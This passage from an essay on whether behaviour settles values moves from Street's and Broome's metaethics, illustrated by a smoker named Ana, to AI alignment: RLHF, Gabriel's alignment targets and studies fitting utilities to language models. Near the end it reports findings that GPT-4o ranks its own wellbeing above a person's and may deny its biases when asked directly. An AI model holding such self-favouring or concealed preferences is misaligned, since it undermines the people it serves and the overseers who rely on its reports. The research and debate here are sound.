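Sharon Street argues that what a person ought to value depends on what follows from the evaluative attitudes that person already has, together with the non-normative facts, so she doesn't try to derive particular values from agency alone. If Ana values her daughter's health above almost everything, and smoke in the flat is damaging it, then Ana ought to care about keeping the flat free of smoke, even if she has never made the connection. Acting or valuing as such contributes only the rules for working out what follows.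 For example, someone who says she has decisive reason to be in Rome tonight and knows she must fly to get there, but sees no reason to fly, doesn't really judge that she has reason to be in Rome.

This makes mistakes about value possible without any standard outside the person. It also means two people with no inconsistencies and no false beliefs could have entirely different values without either being wrong. Street accepts this even for an *ideally coherent Caligula*, a character she takes from Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, and his aim conflicts with nothing else he cares about. Street's theory implies that he has most reason to torture people.

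Street softens this conclusion by noting that real people, including the historical Caligula, are far less coherent, and that nearly all of them care about things that conflict with cruelty. The rest of us, given *our* values, also have excellent reason to stop Caligula and lock him up. Still, most people want to say that he is mistaken as well as dangerous. Street replies that the alternative is worse. Evolution has strongly influenced what we value, so if the truth about value didn't depend on our attitudes, they would come anywhere near it only by a remarkable coincidence. This is a serious argument, but a critic can respond that Caligula is good evidence against the theory, and that our confidence that he ought not to torture people is at least as strong as our confidence in any premise about evolution.

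Street's view is the most useful one in this section for thinking about Ana, because it makes what she ought to value depend on what she already values, which can differ from what she wants or does. Suppose Ana has tried to quit four times because she cares about her daughter and wants to see her grow up. On Street's view, she probably ought to value quitting, and her weekly purchases do little to change that. A contented smoker who has thought carefully about the risks might be right to value smoking, even though she buys the same things. Street's theory is also the bridge premise that connects Ana's attitudes to what she ought to value. Someone who thinks that Caligula ought to care about his victims rejects that premise, and so won't accept that Ana's attitudes alone settle what she ought to value.

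### Taking the means or dropping the end

Whatever Ana ought to value, doesn't she at least commit herself to something by pursuing an end? Suppose she intends to smoke with her neighbour this evening, and the only way to do it is to buy a packet. It is tempting to conclude that she ought to buy one. John Broome, in *Normative Requirements* (1999), and later work, showed why this is too quick. The requirement that connects ends with means has two possible forms, just as "people ought to value what they want" does:

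- **Narrow scope:** if Ana intends to smoke, then she ought to intend to buy a packet.
- **Wide scope:** Ana ought to be such that, if she intends to smoke, she intends to buy a packet.

The wide "ought" applies to the whole conditional, which she can satisfy in more than one way:

| Intends to smoke | Intends to buy a packet | Satisfies the wide requirement |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
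| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

The wide requirement rules out only the second row. If Ana is in that row, she can satisfy the requirement by deciding to buy a packet or by deciding not to smoke. So the requirement and her intention to smoke don't entail that she ought to intend to buy a packet.

The narrow version does let us draw that conclusion, which is a strong reason to doubt that version. If a man intends to murder his wife, and poison is the only means, the narrow version implies that he ought to intend to get poison. People could then create reasons for terrible actions just by deciding to perform them. On the wide version, the man is incoherent if he intends the murder but won't get the poison, but he can end the incoherence by giving up the murder, as he should.

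Niko Kolodny and others have objected that the wide version doesn't distinguish enough between the two ways of satisfying it. Suppose Ana judges that she ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go. She could restore consistency by deciding to go, or by persuading herself that she doesn't need a doctor. The second looks like rationalising. This may show that rationality involves more than a wide requirement. But the objection doesn't help the murderer's argument, because a requirement of rationality concerns how people's attitudes should fit together, and we would still have to show that people ought to satisfy it. Broome believes that people ought to be rational but says he can't prove it.

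The wide requirement does yield an ought about means if we add an ought about ends. If Ana *ought* to intend to smoke, and ought to be such that she intends to buy a packet if she intends to smoke, then she ought to intend to buy a packet. But this argument assumes that she ought to intend to smoke, which is what we were trying to find out.

Another way to derive the ought is to show that Ana can't give up the end. If she couldn't decide not to smoke, taking the means would be the only way left to satisfy the requirement. This helps explain why Gewirth and Korsgaard look for something that every agent must value. Beyleveld's principle, to secure what one needs or give up the end, is an either/or like Broome's. Even under the principle about the conditions of action, Ana ought to defend her ability to act unless she is willing to see it damaged. Some people are willing, including the suicidal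 woman Regan describes, who wants only to be dead and needs her ability to act only until she has brought that about.

Unlike agency, smoking is something people give up every day. It may be incoherent to keep buying cigarettes for years while seeing nothing worthwhile in smoking, but that would show at most that Ana ought either to come to value smoking or to stop buying cigarettes. Nothing in her Friday purchases favours the first option, and her four attempts to quit were attempts at the second. Someone who tells her that she ought to value smoking because she keeps buying cigarettes has to explain why she shouldn't try to quit a fifth time.

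## Building machines that learn values from human choices

Suppose a company is building an assistant that will do Ana's shopping without asking her about every item. Its engineers have her receipts, which include cigarettes, and when the program places an order it must either include cigarettes or leave them out. Either choice reflects some answer to whether what Ana buys is good for her, so the engineers can't put off that question as a philosopher can.

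A program can learn a goal from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that fits what people do. It can also learn from comparisons, in which people pick the better of two of its outputs. Chatbot developers have mostly relied on comparisons. They train a second program, the *reward model*, to give every output a score that predicts people's picks, usually assuming that people are Boltzmann rational. If people pick A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the scores imply that they will pick A over C nine times in ten, because the two odds of three to one multiply to nine to one. The reward model can also score outputs that nobody has compared. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its outputs score highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

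### Where the normative premise comes in

Calculating scores from raters' choices doesn't require a normative premise. The choices are facts, and the scores only estimate what similar raters would pick next. The raters were evaluating a chatbot's outputs, but a record of their evaluations is as factual as a historian's report that a court admired duelling. The developers introduce an "ought" when they decide that the chatbot should produce whatever scores highly. Another company could use the same scores to study the raters' prejudices, or to train a chatbot that avoids what they like.

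Developers also make normative decisions before they have any data, because they choose the raters and tell them what counts as better. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) notes that systems that learn from behaviour require similar decisions about whose conduct to learn from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. He concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because people could be mistaken. That is a good reason to deny that choices entail what a machine should do, though they may still be useful evidence.

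### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things that designers could mean when they say a system should be "aligned" with a person. Suppose Ana types "same as last week, please", and last week's order included a birthday cake:

| Target | What the assistant does | What Ana might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Everything again, including the cake |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Her usual shopping, without the cake |
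| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Cigarettes, even if she has said she wants to quit |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Perhaps no cigarettes |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Fruit and nicotine patches |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Cigarettes only if the smoke won't reach her daughter |

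All six targets would probably lead the assistant to order the same milk and bread, so engineers who tested it only on ordinary groceries might never notice which target they had chosen.

Revealed preferences appeal to engineers because the data are available and an assistant that uses them can act without waiting for instructions. But as Gabriel notes, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and we can learn little from behaviour about situations that people rarely meet, such as emergencies. He also doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what a machine should do. People choose things that harm them, and they adapt to deprivation, as Ana did when she came to dislike nursing. Some of their preferences concern how other people live. If Carl's behaviour shows that he wants the couple upstairs to move out because he disapproves of them, an assistant that serves his revealed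 preferences will help him make the couple miserable so that they leave.

An assistant that serves informed preferences would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would have to correct the choices it observes. Carl might also still be malicious even if he were fully informed. An assistant that serves people's interests instead would not help them harm themselves. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and that doesn't make it right for a machine to steal for them.

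Gabriel therefore favours principles that can combine several of these considerations, such as letting people do as they wish unless they harm others. He thinks designers can choose such principles without first settling whether there are objective values, because in practice a system can only follow somebody's *beliefs* about value. But a society's moral beliefs are facts about it, just as Ana's receipts are facts about her, so following them needs a justification. Gabriel answers that designers should look for a fair way of choosing principles that people who disagree about morality could endorse. This premise is openly normative, and it is more plausible than the premise that systems should follow people's purchases.

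### From preferences to roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the field relies too heavily on preferences at every stage. They attack four theses, and say that most approaches assume at least two of them:

- People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
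- A system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Only the first of these is purely descriptive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to it partly because a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. Suppose Ana and Bea both buy pears over cake, Ana because pears are healthy and Bea because she likes the taste. If the shop starts selling very sweet pears in syrup, an assistant that has only their ranking of pears over cake can't predict which of them would want a tin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling people as first evaluating options by separate standards, such as health and taste, then weighing these against each other where they can, and only then deciding. Someone who can't weigh the standards against each other, for example when choosing between poverty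 in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship, may rank neither option above the other without thinking them equally good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how well they pursue it. An observer could assume that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and so give more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. Ana's decision to quit would then count for more than a purchase she makes in a hurry. The assumption is reasonable, but the observer doesn't learn it from her behaviour, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it partly for its "normative appeal".

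They want designers to follow standards suited to a system's social role instead of following preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in it should negotiate what that ideal requires. A pharmacy's system and a supermarket's system might then respond differently when Ana asks for cigarettes. Her preferences would still matter, since a good assistant usually gives people what they ask for, but the role would determine how much.

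This makes the normative premise easier to see and dispute. However, agreeing on a standard doesn't by itself make it a good one, as the regiment's duelling code showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't rely on agreement alone, because they want standards that bring mutual benefit and limit harm. It is harder to decide what designers should do while the parties still disagree, and disagreement over cigarettes could last a long time.

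### Two claims about behavioural data

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues from Hume's law that data about behaviour cannot determine what a system ought to value. When someone picks one output over another, the choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system's training, but the recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioural data will help, because what people chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct.

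This conflates two claims. The first is that choices leave us uncertain about what people *want*. Whether a choice came from a whim, a commitment or a misunderstanding is a factual question. The second is that what people want doesn't entail what anyone *ought* to value or do. The complete file on Ana would remove all our uncertainty about her wants, but the engineers would still have to decide whether to order the cigarettes.

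De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, works on the factual problem. He treats values as psychological facts and points out that people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. We can be confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, even if she has never seen one, because we know that she cares about her health. He proposes that machines should infer values from other values in the same way. A person's value for an outcome o is

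V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes she cares about,

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is the difference that she *believes* it makes to the chance of that outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters to her.

Suppose Ana gives smoking a value of 2 for its own sake and staying healthy a value of 50, compared with 0 for falling ill. If she believes that smoking has no effect on her health, its total value to her is 2. If she learned that it lowered her chance of staying healthy by ten percentage points, the effect on her health would contribute −0.1 × 50 = −5, and the total would be −3. The formula gives both what she values now and what she would value if she knew better, but it doesn't determine which the assistant should use. De Font-Reaulx ends with nearly the same case, and leaves open whether an AI should help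 someone smoke if he values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has negligible effects on his health. Better psychology couldn't answer that question.

### May a designer just assume the premise?

An engineer could reply that nobody needs to derive the premise. A pharmacist who assumes that it is good to relieve Ana's pain can use data to work out the dose, even though the data don't prove that pain is bad. Similarly, designers could assume that the assistant should satisfy Ana's informed preferences, and use her behaviour to estimate them. Some researchers already take roughly this approach with *assistance games*. The machine's goal is to maximise the person's utility function, which it doesn't know and has to learn about by interacting with her.

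Spizzirri answers that this only moves the is-ought gap. He argues that the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice", and that it is false if Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

But Hume asked authors to state the premise that bridges the gap. Once designers include it, their argument no longer violates Hume's law, and a critic has to show that the premise is false. Berlin's view might show this, but it is a separate and disputed claim about values. Spizzirri also seems to misidentify the normative commitment, which is that the machine should *maximise* a utility function representing what Ana cares about. Whether one function can represent this is largely a factual question, and the answer may well be no.

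If the answer is no, designers could let the machine leave some options unranked. Spizzirri objects that it still has to act, so it must either weigh the values anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. But choosing arbitrarily isn't always a failure. If cake and a pear are both acceptable ways for Ana to balance taste against health, an assistant that tosses a coin between them does nothing wrong. The objection is stronger when a mistake would be serious, and asking her seems sensible then.

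Spizzirri's worry about premises that nobody revises is more persuasive. Suppose designers build a system to act only with users' consent, which they define as explicit approval. Years later, users approve almost anything because they have grown attached to the system. The premise that it should respect consent may still be right, but explicit approval is no longer a good test of consent. Spizzirri wants systems that keep revising their values through contact with people who argue about morality. He concedes that this wouldn't solve the is-ought problem. A record of people's corrections is still a record of what they did, so someone would have to decide whose corrections should count.

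Researchers often don't state the premise. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. These figures probably overstate how common preference-based methods are in the field, because the researchers searched for papers citing four well-known ones, most of which are about training models on human feedback. The readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

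Researchers can report a better way to predict which outputs raters will pick without saying whether the raters are right. They need a theory of value when they describe the resulting system as aligned with human values. Smart and colleagues quote a careful exception from 2022, in which OpenAI researchers wrote that they had aligned a model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and staff, and not with "any broader notion of 'human values'".

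Instead of observing Ana's choices, engineers can ask a language model, a program trained to produce text, how much she would pay for things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers are consistent. If a model estimates that Ana would pay 8 euros for cigarettes and 3 for fruit, it should also estimate that she would pay 5 to exchange the fruit for the cigarettes. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. A model's estimates of Ana's preferences may therefore be inconsistent even if her purchases fit one ordering.

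### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have also asked whether language models have preferences of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer. The models only answered "A" or "B", and their answers did not bring about either state, so these are mainly *stated* preferences, as the researchers point out.

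The model answers each question 20 times, ten with the options in one order and ten in the other. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as indifferent between the two options. This is sensible, but treating the order as mere framing relies on a judgement that it shouldn't matter.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for noise. The utility of outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

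P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues predicted which option a model would usually choose in pairs they had not used to estimate the utilities. They were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but only 50.3% of the time for a program that answered at random. This test is therefore harder to pass than some of the tests for shoppers, which even random purchases can satisfy. The fit was generally better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted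 utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found some disturbing preferences. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To estimate the exchange rates, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country. If a is 1 for two countries and their values of b differ by 2.3, one life from the favoured country has the same utility as ten from the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The exact rates deserve some caution, because an error of 0.7 in that difference would double or halve the rate.

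### How stable are these preferences?

Later work has confirmed that one utility function can predict most of a model's answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted, on average, 94.4% of the comparisons not used to fit the function. But it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a more demanding requirement, that a model which chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B. They took 100 of the original descriptions, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6% when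 it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so the larger of the two models was less coherent on this test.

The test is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. It also depends on a judgement about which version is better. The researchers checked those judgements with other language models and human reviewers, which makes obvious errors less likely, but a low score could still partly reflect a model that doesn't treat the change as an improvement.

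The inconsistencies don't seem to be random slips either. If a model has one noisy ordering, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those picks. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that seven models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

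One hypothesis is that a language model with inconsistent preferences switches between several orderings, each consistent by itself, because it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values. A mixture of orderings often predicted the answers better than a single ordering. But for some models this was also true of questions about which of two cities has more people, where the different orderings are presumably conflicting guesses about population. A better fit from a mixture therefore doesn't show that a model has several sets of values.

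Other features that ought to be irrelevant can change the answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' choices varied with the order of the options, the character a model was playing and how researchers presented the task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models rarely choose in cycles between gambles, but distinguishes this consistency from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. A model could rank outcomes consistently within each wording of a question but rank them differently from one wording to another.

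These results are compatible with the good fit Mazeika and colleagues found. Their headline figure measures how often the utilities predict which option a model *usually* picks under their procedure. It can be over 90% even if the remaining answers go wrong systematically and a different procedure would produce a different ordering.

### A coherent ordering that nobody wanted to obey

Suppose, despite these doubts, that GPT-4o has a coherent ordering in which its own wellbeing ranks above a person's. Mazeika and colleagues called some of the values they found undesirable, and did not infer that the model ought to value itself more highly than a person. They proposed changing models' utilities, which they called *utility control*. As a trial, they simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models playing citizens whose profiles were drawn from US census data. They then trained a small model,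 Llama-3.1-8B, to give the assembly's answers. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

If the same method had revealed an equally coherent ordering in Ana's choices, many designers would have built an assistant to satisfy it. There may be good reasons for treating her differently from a chatbot. Her life can go well or badly, and she has a right to run it, whereas a company is responsible for how its chatbot behaves. But these reasons are normative and don't depend on how well a utility function fits the data. If a person consistently valued some people's lives at a tenth of others', coherence wouldn't give that person's ordering authority either.

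The assembly's answers don't settle what the model should value either, since they are facts about what simulated citizens chose. Mazeika and colleagues defend using them by arguing that citizens' assemblies represent the public and tend to produce balanced, considered judgements. That defence assumes that a model ought to reflect such judgements. It also assumes that language models playing citizens will choose as real citizens would, which researchers could check by convening a real assembly.
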